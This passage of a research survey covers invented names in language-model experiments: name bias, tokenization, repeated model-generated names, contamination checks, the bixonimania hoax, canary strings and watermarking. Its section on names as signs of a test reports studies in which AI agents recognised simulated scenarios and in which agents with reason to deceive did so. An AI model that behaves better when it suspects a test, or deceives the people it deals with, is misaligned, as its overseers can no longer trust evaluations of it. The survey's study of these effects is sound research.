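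Names still affect the output of newer models. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave five small models sentences with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and two first names to choose from. Across 300,000 answers, the models tended to choose names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of white Americans.

Some of the preference for older names is reasonable, because several of the sentences were about people with a pension plan or a 45th birthday. The order of the names also mattered more than anything about the names themselves. The odds of choosing the first name over the second were between 2.5 and 22 to 1, depending on the model, while putting the more masculine name second multiplied the odds of choosing the first by 1.3 to 2.2.

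A name is still a weaker signal than an explicit description. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models' decisions showed less bias when a person's name indicated race and gender than when the prompt stated them directly. A name's associations also vary with the sentence. Bhetwal and colleagues found that a sentence about a fight with a spouse drew more female names than average, so a name that seems neutral in one question may not be in another.

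### Tokens and fragments

Two names can suggest the same kind of person but split into different numbers of tokens. "Emily" is a single token in many models, whereas "Emilee" may be two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 4,052 were a single token in all of them.

They then built 200 pairs, each with a one-token name and a name of two or three tokens. The names in a pair were similar in length, in frequency among Florida voters, and in the race and gender they suggested. Each name went into prompts about a fellowship, a job, a medical assessment or a loan. Partway through the model's processing, the researchers measured the probability of adjectives that fitted the decision and combined them into a score:

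score = sum over adjectives of (probability of the adjective × its weight)

For the fellowship, "excellent" had a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the medical assessment, where a high score meant more concern, "worried" had a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88.

On average, one-token names scored higher in all four settings, by 0.131 for the fellowship and 0.051 for the loan. The same names also scored higher for medical concern, so these gaps don't show that the models simply favoured them. The gap varied widely between models. It was at least 0.154 in every setting for Qwen, at most 0.026 for Llama, and negative for loans in the third model, Ministral. By the final stage of processing, the gaps for jobs and medical concern had reversed.

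An internal difference need not change the model's answer, which may be why Bhetwal and colleagues found no sign that the number of tokens affected which name a model chose. Nayeem and Rafiei also point out that they couldn't observe how often each name had appeared in pretraining, so tokens may not be the cause.

Neither study used invented names, but the finding matters for such names because they almost always consist of several tokens. Replacing "Emily" with "klarbu" therefore changes the number of tokens as well as the familiarity of the name. Using "Emilee" as the real name would at least reduce the difference in token count.

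The fragments that make up invented names have associations of their own. Chinese names usually have two or three characters, and *Characterizing Bias* (2025) found that models' preferences for particular characters partly explained which names they chose. Gupta and colleagues provide evidence that even words with no history have associations. In their SENSE study, students' impressions of nonce words partly agreed with a computer program's ratings.

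Gupta and colleagues built the program by training a small neural network on the internal representations that BERT, a language model, has of about 24,000 ordinary English words. The network learned to predict how strongly people connect each word with hearing, taste and so on. They then applied it to nonce words from Wuggy. It rated "sweadles" highly for the hands and arms, for example, and "rehotes" for sight. The network was not trained on any human ratings of nonce words, so its agreement with the students must come from how BERT represents unfamiliar strings of letters.

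The agreement extended to groups of letters within the words for sensations inside the body (correlation 0.63) but not for hearing, although the agreement on whole words was nearly as strong for hearing. The study covered single words outside any sentence, in a model from 2018. It shows that a nonce word's representation isn't blank, but it doesn't show that a current model would answer questions about sweadles differently from questions about rehotes.

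### When a language model writes the names

Language models can invent a name for a Norwegian chemist or a failed airline in seconds, but they keep producing the same names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for a story, with no further instructions, and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one word from a set of just 11. Three of those words were names: Elias (in 26.5% of the stories), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%).

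These names are uncommon in human writing. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's public training data and found that the 11 words were rare in its pretraining text too. They were more common in the stories used in post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the first of these stages, where the model imitates examples, to 8.0% and 10.9% in the two later stages, which reward preferred answers. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that these stages favour inoffensive stories, but did not test this.

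A researcher who looked up "Elara" in the pretraining text would conclude that the model has barely learned the name, but it is one of the names the model generates most often.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested ways to prevent the repetition. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

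chance of a match = sum over names of *c*(*c* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

Here *c* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the total number of characters. Without any remedy, the average was 7.3%. At that rate, if a researcher created 100 people in separate requests, about 360 of the 4,950 possible pairs would share a name.

| Remedy | Chance of a match (%) | Real first names, English stories (%) | Real first names, German stories (%) |
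|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 52.2 | 42.7 |
| Ban the model's 20 favourite names | 1.6 | 20.2 | 8.7 |
| Have a reviewer reject overused names | 1.0 | 37.7 | 20.8 |
| Choose among several sets of names | 0.4 | 43.7 | 41.9 |

"Real" here means the name is in an official register of first names. The registers differ in coverage, so the percentages are comparable only within a language.

Telling a model to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning specific names did, but the models began repeating other names, including some that nobody has. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named characters before the ban, named 78 Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

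In the most successful remedy, the model writes the story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names, with a probability for each. A program scores every name by how often the model has used it, in earlier stories or in the current batch. One version then chooses a set at random, with

chance of choosing a set ∝ model's probability for the set × *e*^(−λ*s*)

where *s* is the total score of its names and λ sets the penalty for repetition. The version in the table is stricter. It takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%.

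A program that rejects repeated names is bound to do well on a measure of repetition. Some of its advantage came from surnames, because the measure counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues counted only first names, the program was barely ahead of the reviewer (1.00% against 1.08%). It also needed 3.3 times as many tokens as writing the story normally.

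An experimenter who needs names but no stories can simply use a random name generator. *PersonaBench* (2025) did this after finding that a model asked to fill in personal profiles produced many duplicates, especially as the number of people grew. The model still filled in the rest of each profile.

### What repeated names do to an experiment

Suppose that 15 of 100 invented scientists are called Elara. If the name makes a model slightly more likely to guess astronomy as her field, the same bias affects all 15 items, and adding more Elaras won't average it out. The items can also interfere with one another. A model that learns Elara Voss's birthplace may give the same answer for Elara Thorne, because the names begin with the same tokens. The experiment therefore has fewer than 100 independent items.

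The problem is worse when the name is the answer. If the question is who founded an invented company and the answer is Elias, a model may get it right just by giving the name it generates most often. The same can happen with other details that a language model makes up, such as the birth years of TOFU's first invented authors.

Using a different model for each dataset offers limited protection. Hamilton and Mimno found that all four models used nearly all of the common words, though in different proportions. Two research groups with no contact could therefore each invent an Elara Voss, and their results would look like independent confirmation even though both might depend on the same name. Once one group publishes its data, the name may also enter the training data of later models before the other group tests them.

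### Names as signs of a test

An artificial name may also give a model evidence that it is in an experiment. This matters most in studies of behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive someone, because a model may behave better when its input looks like a test.

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had models play dishonest sellers in an online marketplace. One model reasoned that handles containing "example.com", a domain reserved for use in examples, "suggest this is a simulated scenario". The study counts such remarks as awareness of a test, but not remarks about playing a role, since the prompt had told the models to play one.

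Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *TRILEMMA*, counted remarks of this kind in a simulated company where AI agents assign work on behalf of five employees. They examined the written reasoning of 350 agents from seven models in three steps, with a language model as the judge:

1. The judge flagged any agent whose reasoning seemed to treat the situation as artificial.
2. It listed each such sentence and labelled its subject. The label "fictionality" was for remarks that the people or the world are not real.
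3. It reread each sentence in context and rejected those that were true within the simulation.

The third step made a large difference, because a simple search for remarks that the people or the world were made up would have found nearly three times the true number. Of 385 sentences labelled "fictionality", only 137 treated the people or the world as made up. Most of the others were about the AI agents, which exist in this company, so an agent that wrote "Dan's agent = me" was correct.

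Of the 350 agents, 90 treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed, and 71 of these came from two DeepSeek models. Fifty-eight of the 90 suspected that the people, the world or the data were invented, often because of an odd detail such as a timestamp. These counts include only suspicions that the models wrote down. Taraz and colleagues found little sign that suspicion changed behaviour. Among agents with a reason to deceive, 83% of those that suspected a test deceived, compared with 74% of those that showed no awareness, and most of the difference arose because the two groups contained different models.

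These results don't show how much names contribute to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many features of a scenario could raise that suspicion. To isolate the effect of names, a researcher would have to run the same scenario with ordinary names, stock names such as Elara Voss, and strange names such as Zorvath, changing nothing else. No published experiment seems to do this.

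It isn't obvious which invented names would seem most suspicious. Zorvath looks invented to a person, but real company names and usernames can be just as odd. Elara Voss looks more natural, and a model would have to recognize it as the kind of name it tends to generate to find it suspicious. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which language models couldn't reliably detect the stock phrases and clichés typical of AI writing, so a model may well miss such names too.

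### Strange names or plausible ones?

Researchers give language models opposite instructions about whether invented names should resemble real ones. *NeoQA* (2025), which tests models on invented news events, asked for realistic names and told its model to avoid "names that are clearly fictional". *MemoReason* (2026) banned ordinary first names, surnames and city names, slight edits of them, and real roots with an added ending such as *-ian* or *-ish*.

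*MemoReason*'s rules make it less likely that a model has read about an invented name or will associate it with a real one. But the names that pass tend to be long strings of unusual tokens, so a low score may reflect the model's trouble with the name itself. *NeoQA*'s names fit naturally into a news report, but they evoke whatever the model associates with their nationality, gender and age, and some probably belong to real people.

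Whether a plausible or a strange name is better depends on which error would do more harm. If an experiment tests whether a model can answer without having learned a fact, a plausible name is risky because it may help the model guess. A strange name is riskier in a simulated workplace, where the model should behave as it would with real colleagues. When invented people are compared with real ones, strange names add a second difference to the one under study.

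An experiment needs more than one invented name, whichever kind the researcher chooses, because a model's individual answers can change with the name, as they did in the COMPS experiments.

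## How can one check that a model has never seen an invented name?

An invented name works as a control only if the model hasn't come across it in training. Researchers can search the training text of a few models, but for most they have to rely on weaker evidence. A name that passes every check today may also fail once someone publishes it.

### How an index finds a string

An index built in advance lets a program search a training corpus for "klarbu" or any other name without reading the whole corpus each time. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses an index based on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it.

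Take the text "aabaca". A suffix is everything from one position to the end. If we number the positions from 0, the six suffixes in alphabetical order are:

| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | a |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca |
| 3 | 1 | abaca |
| 4 | 3 | aca |
| 5 | 2 | baca |
| 6 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column, 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The program stores only these numbers and the text, since it can look up the suffixes when it needs them. Suffixes that begin with the same string are always next to each other. To count "a", the program finds the first and last rows that begin with it. These are rows 1 and 4, so there are four occurrences, and the middle column gives their positions. The string "bb" would be between "baca" and "ca", but there is no row there, so its count is zero.

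Because the list is in order, the program can start in the middle, check whether the string belongs before or after that point, and ignore the other half. With 1.4 trillion positions, it finds one end of the block in about 41 such steps. The program by Liu and colleagues counts a string in a corpus of that size in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array.

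This index consists of tokens, and a tokenizer may split a name differently after a space than after a quotation mark, so a single search can miss some occurrences. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by indexing the raw characters. It also compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text, which makes searches slower, although counting a short string still takes less than half a second. However, a search of raw characters can overcount, because a name like "Mara" also occurs in "Marathon".

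Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora: Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion). Xu and colleagues also indexed the Pile, along with DCLM-baseline (17 terabytes) and three snapshots of the web from early 2025. The snapshots come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies much of the text in many training corpora. Anyone can search both sets of indexes online.

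### Four checks, from strongest to weakest

An exact search of the model's training corpus gives the best evidence. This is possible for Pythia and GPT-J, which were trained on the Pile, for T5, which was trained on C4, and for the OLMo models. Srinivas and colleagues used the Pile to check that their invented names were rare.

An exact search misses a name with a different spelling, a missing accent, or a line break or hyphen in the middle. A search of only the pretraining data can also miss names that appear in the post-training data. The name "Elara", for example, was more common in OLMo 3's post-training data than in its pretraining data. A thorough check therefore includes the post-training data, if the developers have released it.

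If a model's developers keep their training data private, the next best check is to search a similar open corpus. A match is a good reason to drop the name, because other developers have probably collected the same page. Finding no match is less informative. The three Common Crawl snapshots contain 28 terabytes of text, less than 3% of the roughly 1,000 terabytes in the full archive. A private corpus may also include books, licensed archives and other material never on the open web.

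A third check is to look the name up in a gazetteer (a directory of place names), in similar lists of surnames, companies and drugs, and on the web. The lists are good at detecting accidental matches, such as a random string of syllables that is also the name of a village. But a name missing from every list may still be in use elsewhere, for example as a nickname on a forum. A web search covers more, but search engines correct unusual spellings, leave out many pages and report only rough counts. They also search the current web, whereas the model trained on older pages, some of which no longer exist.

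The last check is to question the model about the name before the experiment. This works for every model and covers every stage of training, but the answers are hard to interpret. A detailed answer doesn't prove that the name was in the training data, because language models readily give birthplaces for people who don't exist. A model that gives no answer may still have seen the name, since models can recognize facts that they can't produce. More elaborate methods try to detect from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such methods often did no better than random guessing, and for that reason it focuses on a model with public training data.

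A model's answers to questions about a name are weak evidence of whether the name was in its training text, but they can be good evidence of what the model can do with the name. If an experimenter plans to teach a model that Tavoxidine treats migraine, and the model beforehand picks migraine from a list of illnesses no more often than chance, any earlier exposure to the name matters little for the experiment.

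### When does a zero count?

A search can return zero matches even when the name is in the corpus. The script may have queried the wrong index, added a space to the end of every name or recorded a network error as a zero. Researchers studying invented names hope for a zero, so nobody is likely to question it.

To catch failed searches, researchers should include strings known to be in the corpus in every batch. If the search misses one of them, they should discard all the zero counts in that batch. The control strings should resemble the invented names as closely as possible. Finding "Paris" shows that the connection works, but not that the search can find a rare name made of four tokens. A better control is an unusual name from a document picked at random from the corpus, in the same format as the invented names.

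### Is 99 matches the same as none?

Sui and colleagues treated a name as unseen if it had fewer than 100 matches in OLMo-2's training data, a much looser standard than zero. They were testing whether models could plausibly reconstruct missing events in the lives of real but little-known people, whom they took from an archive of Black writing with 20,686 documents. They collected up to 10,000 names, kept those that were rare in the archive but appeared in at least three documents, and searched for them in the whole of OLMo-2's public training data. This left 322 names, which they reduced to 156 by hand, mostly by removing duplicates and people mentioned only in passing.

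They had earlier applied the same threshold to whole documents by searching for each sentence separately and adding up the matches. They classed 21% of the documents as seen. Some tolerance for matches makes sense because a long interview is bound to contain sentences such as "Thank you very much", which also occur in many unrelated texts.

As a check, they had OLMo-2 continue 500 documents from each group. Its continuations were slightly closer to the original text for the seen documents than for the unseen ones (average similarity 0.301 against 0.278). This suggests that the two groups differ on average, but it doesn't show that 100 is the right cutoff or test the threshold for names.

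The best argument for tolerating matches to a name is that many may be about somebody else. All 99 matches for a woman called Mary Johnson could be about other people with that name. The search can also find a name inside a longer word, such as "Ann" in "Annex", so Sui and colleagues read a sample of the passages around names with few matches. But if all 99 matches were about the right person, the model could have learned a lot about her. One of the Hubble models memorized biographies that appeared only 16 times in its training text, although that text was much smaller than OLMo-2's.

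A threshold of 100 matches is therefore defensible if the researcher has read enough of them to know that most are irrelevant, and if a lower threshold, such as 10, gives similar results. Even then, "rarely seen" would be more accurate than "unseen".

Researchers seldom have a reason to accept any matches for a distinctive invented name, because they can replace a name like "Tavoxidine" in a minute. Sui and colleagues couldn't do this with a historical person. An invented person with an ordinary name, such as Denise Okafor, is an exception because real people almost certainly share the name. In that case, researchers can search for the name and the planted fact together. The index by Liu and colleagues can find documents that contain several given strings, so it could show whether any page mentions both "Denise Okafor" and "chemist".

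### The disease that stopped being new

A name can also pass every check and later stop being new to models. The best-known case began in early 2024, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had been teaching students where language models get their data and wanted an example they could follow from a web page to a chatbot's answer.

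Bixonimania is an invented disease whose symptoms are sore eyes and pink eyelids from the blue light of screens. The team that invented it wrote two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Both preprints listed Lazljiv Izgubljenovic as the lead author, a name that roughly means "lying loser".

Anyone who read the preprints could have seen that they were fake. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial in which "fifty made-up individuals" spent four weeks near a special lamp. The lamp's "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Some participants have skin types Q and Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. The paper credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". At least one of the preprints contained the sentence "This entire paper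 is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature.

Chatbots were already describing the invented disease bixonimania in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described the symptoms, the chatbot never suggested bixonimania first. It would go through conjunctivitis and allergies, ask about screens, and suggest bixonimania only after ruling out other conditions.

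The disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, Cureus. For *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In their discussion, they present bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and say that research on the mechanism is under way. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the disease seem better established to language models, though she offers no test of this.

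Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. Nature published its report on 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The server has also taken down the first. Both had been online for nearly two years, and withdrawing a preprint doesn't remove it from existing copies of the web or from models trained on those copies.

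Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article and has been in the news as a hoax. A model trained on this coverage may have learned of the disease as something famous that doesn't exist, like Sherlock Holmes. An experimenter who used the word today as an example of an unfamiliar disease would partly be testing the model's recall of the hoax.

### Training or live search?

The chatbots' information about the disease could have come from their training data or from a web search during the conversation. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* gives an example of live search. Two days after the US attack on Caracas, ChatGPT looked up the news and correctly answered a question about the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the underlying model in that time.

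Similar reasoning applies to bixonimania. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024, and the chatbots were giving these answers in April. A few weeks is very little time to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model, so the earliest answers more likely came from live search. Later answers could have come from live search or training data. Osmanovic Thunström designed the pages so that Common Crawl would collect them and they would reach the training data, but she also mentions that chatbots now take information from the internet in real time.

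To tell whether a model learned about bixonimania in training or found it through web search, a researcher could turn off search or run a downloaded model offline. The researcher could then compare a version whose training data ended before March 2024 with a later one. If only the later version links pink eyelids to bixonimania, it probably learned the link in training.

The wording of the question matters too. Models often elaborate on any medical term in a prompt, as they did with "serum neurostatin", so a confident answer to "What is bixonimania?" may be based only on the question. Asking the same question about a second invented disease that nobody has written about would show how much of the answer is improvised. If a model gives the name when told only the symptoms, that is much better evidence that it has seen the name, because it could hardly guess a word like "bixonimania".

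Live search can spoil an experiment even if the model was never trained on the invented names. Once the researchers put their dataset online, a chatbot with web access may find the answers during the test.

### Published datasets and how to protect them

Most invented entities become public when researchers publish a dataset so that others can check and reuse it. Later web crawls collect the dataset.

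Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens to test questions in general. They cut each test entry into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and searched for every piece:

contamination of an entry = number of pieces found in the corpus / total number of pieces

An entry counted as clean if the result was below 20% and dirty if it was at least 80%. Of 24 widely used tests, 12 had a non-trivial number of contaminated entries. Most of the questions that were found appeared with the correct answer.

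The highest contamination figure was for SQuAD, a reading test, where it reached 40%. This may overstate the problem, because for reading tests Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. Many of the matches could therefore be copies of Wikipedia articles that have nothing to do with the test. Matches for a dataset about invented people can't be explained this way, because text about those people can come only from the dataset or from people discussing it.

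Researchers can keep their materials new by regenerating them for every test, as PhantomWiki allows. The method used for SynthWorlds could also give the same facts new names. But two laboratories would then test different items, and some sets will be harder than others. Regeneration also fails if the program uses a language model to generate names and the model reuses a familiar one, such as Elara Voss.

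Researchers can also delay the release until the experiments are over. In the meantime nobody else can check the materials, and testing a company's model still means sending the company the questions. As a compromise, researchers can publish most of the items and hold back a random sample. If a later model does much better on the published items than on the held-back ones, it has probably trained on the published items.

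A canary string is a long random code that the creators of a dataset put into every file. Developers can then search for the code and leave those files out of their training data. Researchers can also give a model the first half of the code and see whether it supplies the rest, which is nearly impossible to guess by chance.

Canary strings protect a dataset only if developers choose to filter for them. Filtering also misses copies that lack the string, such as a news article that quotes three of the questions. If a model can complete the string, it has seen some page that contained it, though perhaps not the dataset itself. If it can't, it may still have seen the dataset and failed to memorize a meaningless string.

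### Planting facts to detect training

The same leakage can help people find out whether a developer has trained a model on their text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that owners plant invented facts in their web pages as a watermark. If a model can reproduce those facts, its developer probably trained it on the pages.

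The main example is an invented dish called Heritage Pie. A language model suggested the name and a list of possible values for each detail, and the researchers picked one value from each list at random. The pie came from Argentina and contained pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model wrote many different documents about it.

To test for the watermark, they measured a model's loss on the planted fact, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina", and on 1,000 control facts with other details from the same lists, such as "Heritage Pie is from France". They then calculated

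*z* = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the control facts) / standard deviation of the control losses

For example, if the controls have an average loss of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a loss of 4.4 on the planted fact gives a *z* of −3. A score below −1.7 would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

The name doesn't have to be new, because it appears in both the planted fact and the controls. Some restaurant may well have sold a heritage pie. The test requires only that no other text connects the pie with this combination of details. It also matters that the researchers chose the country at random, because if they had picked the most natural-sounding one, an untrained model might have preferred it too.

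Cui and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on 100 million tokens of web text. They could detect the watermark at every document length they tried when they planted at least 256 documents. The signal was stronger when the facts had more details and weaker when the training corpus was ten times as large.

They then continued pretraining two larger models on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie, and afterwards fine-tuned both on ordinary trivia questions.

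| | OLMo-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| *z* after continued pretraining | −5.73 | −5.15 |
| *z* after fine-tuning on trivia | −4.60 | −4.83 |
| Correct answers about the pie (%) | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| *z* based on those answers | 15.78 | 14.81 |

The last two rows come from a version of the test for commercial models that return text but no probabilities. The researchers asked each question 100 times and compared the model's accuracy with the score it would have got if random combinations of details had been the right answers. In these rows, a high *z* means that the model has learned the planted details.

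A watermark, unlike a canary string, has to escape notice, because a developer who has taken text without permission would want to remove it. Cui and colleagues compared their watermark with three others, which used random characters, a repeated passage and slightly altered copies of a passage. A filter that looked for word sequences with unusual frequency or loss could detect all three, but the documents about the pie resembled ordinary web text.

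However, the conditions were favourable. The 1,000 documents made up about half a per cent of the additional training text and came at the end of the models' pretraining. The same share of a five-trillion-token corpus would be 25 billion tokens, far more than any website's owner could plant. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments only stand in for full-scale training, but they expect the method to work there because earlier watermarks made of random characters did.

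The watermarks also add false statements to the web, as bixonimania did. Cui and colleagues left out medicine and law for this reason, and suggest hiding the text so that ordinary visitors to a page never see it.

Experimenters can use the same calculation before they train a model on invented facts. For 100 facts, the *z* scores should be centred on zero, with about five below −1.7 by chance. Many more than five would suggest that the model has already seen the facts or can predict them from the names.

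## How much has a model read about a real name, and why do estimates go wrong?

An invented name that passes every check has a footprint of zero, because the model has read nothing about it. A real name's footprint can be almost any size. Chan, Huang and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) that "China" appears 441 million times in OLMo-2's pretraining text and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times. A little-known chemist's name might appear 20 times.

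These differences affect how researchers interpret a score gap between real and invented names. Suppose a model scores 40 points higher with real names. If the advantage comes from what the model has read, it should be large for famous names and small for obscure ones. If it is just as large for obscure names, something else, such as awkward tokens in the invented names, may be lowering their scores. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to estimate how much the model has read about each real name.

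### Six measures

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Exact-match count | Occurrences of one precise string in a corpus |
| Linked-entity count | Mentions of one particular person, place or thing, whatever words the text uses |
| Co-occurrence count | Documents or sentences that mention two things together |
| Wikipedia page views | Visits to the article about the entity |
| Search-engine hits | A search engine's estimate of how many web pages match the name |
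| The model's own report | The model's rating of how familiar or popular the entity is |

Only the first three estimates use the training text. Page views measure readers' interest, search hits reflect today's web, and a model's rating measures the model rather than its training data.

Researchers can count how often a text mentions an entity by running an entity linker, a program that uses context to match each mention to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran one over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the Pile and C4. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such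 documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. They also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost the most documents, so the documents probably helped the model answer correctly.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents they had counted, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Still, the count of documents with both names predicted accuracy better than a count of either name alone. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the single-name counts no longer predicted accuracy.

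Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, counted a match only when both names were in the same sentence. This excludes many irrelevant documents, but it also misses a fact spread over two sentences. Aliases can also cause false matches. "Boeing" is both an alias of the company and part of "Boeing 747", so a simple text search could count every mention of the plane as a statement about who makes it. The curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their results predicts a 12% chance that a model will choose the right answer about a fact with no matches. The models may have guessed, or the count may have missed sentences that stated the fact.

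### Counting Buffalo

Buffalo is a city in New York State, but the word also refers to an animal, a football team and a style of chicken wing. The table shows what two string searches would find in a small hypothetical corpus.

| Page | References to the city | Matches for "Buffalo" | Matches for "Buffalo, New York" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history of the city, with the full name once, "Buffalo" alone four times, and "the city" or "it" ten times | 15 | 5 | 1 |
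| A report on a Buffalo Bills game | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| A recipe for Buffalo wings | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A shop's website, with its address on all 200 pages | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| A Chinese article that calls the city 水牛城 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 227 | 216 | 201 |

The totals are close only because the shop's address makes up most of each. The address is boilerplate, text that a website repeats on every page, and a model learns little about Buffalo from reading it 200 times. It could learn much about the city only from the other 27 references. A search for "Buffalo" finds 5 of them, along with 11 mentions of a team and a dish. A search for "Buffalo, New York" finds one of the 27.

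Adding nicknames to the search would find more references, but also more false matches. "The Queen City" can mean Buffalo, Cincinnati or Charlotte. "City of Light" is another of Buffalo's recorded aliases, but it usually means Paris.

A good entity linker would exclude the team and the wings but still count the 200 addresses. If it handled only English, it would also miss the Chinese article. Counting where Buffalo appears with Lake Erie would leave out the addresses, but counting where it appears with New York would include all of them. Page views could jump after a snowstorm without any change in the text a model was trained on. A search engine would mix the city with everything else called Buffalo, and a researcher who asked a model to rate "Buffalo" couldn't be sure which Buffalo it had rated.

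### How much does entity linking help?

*LMEnt* compared several string searches of English Wikipedia with retrieval based on labelled mentions of entities. The labels came from Wikipedia's own links, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Each method retrieved passages about 1,000 entities, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each passage mentioned the right entity.

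The labels found more correct passages than string search did for 66.3 to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. Even when the researchers retrieved many passages per entity, at least 97% of those found through labels were correct, compared with 84% for a case-sensitive search for the main name and 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. Overall, adding aliases hurt the results more than it helped.

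This test is less informative about pronouns. Leaving out the labels for indirect mentions hardly changed the results, but Gemini was given only a short stretch of text around each mention, often too little to tell who "he" was. Labelling is also slow, taking five days on eight powerful graphics processors for 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, labelling the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models would take about 28 years.

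The researchers also trained models on the labelled text and compared how well several measures predicted accuracy. The best predictor was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views and counts of either one alone. The wording of the mentions may matter too. Among frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both entities outright, instead of using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president".

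### The same person under another name

A model may correctly answer a question about someone under one name but not another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected 14,672 facts and found other names for their subjects through Wikipedia's redirects, which take a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. They asked 13 models about each fact using the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and at least one other name.

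Using a different name for the same person often changed the answer. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but labeled Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The same model labeled José García Castro a baseball player but correctly identified him as a soccer player under the name Pepillo II. Changes in punctuation or accents made much less difference than abbreviations and entirely different names.

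For the ten models with public pretraining text, Nishida and colleagues used an entity linker to count all mentions of each subject and those that used the exact name in the question. The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly accuracy is related to one count after accounting for the other.

| Name in the question | All mentions, adjusted for this name | This name, adjusted for all mentions |
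|---|---|---|
| Article title | 0.102 to 0.197 | −0.084 to 0.010 |
| Another name | 0.065 to 0.151 | 0.033 to 0.114 |

For the article title, the count of that exact name added almost no predictive power beyond the total count for all of the entity's names. Text that calls Pelé "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" apparently helps a model answer questions about him, but an exact-match count for "Pelé" would miss it. For other names, both counts mattered, though all these correlations are weak.

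The analysis leaves out the rarest names because the researchers dropped every case with a count of zero, since the linker might have failed to recognize the name. Only 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name remained in the analysis that used the Pile. The excluded names are probably the closest to invented names in how much a model has read about them.

### Page views and the model's opinion

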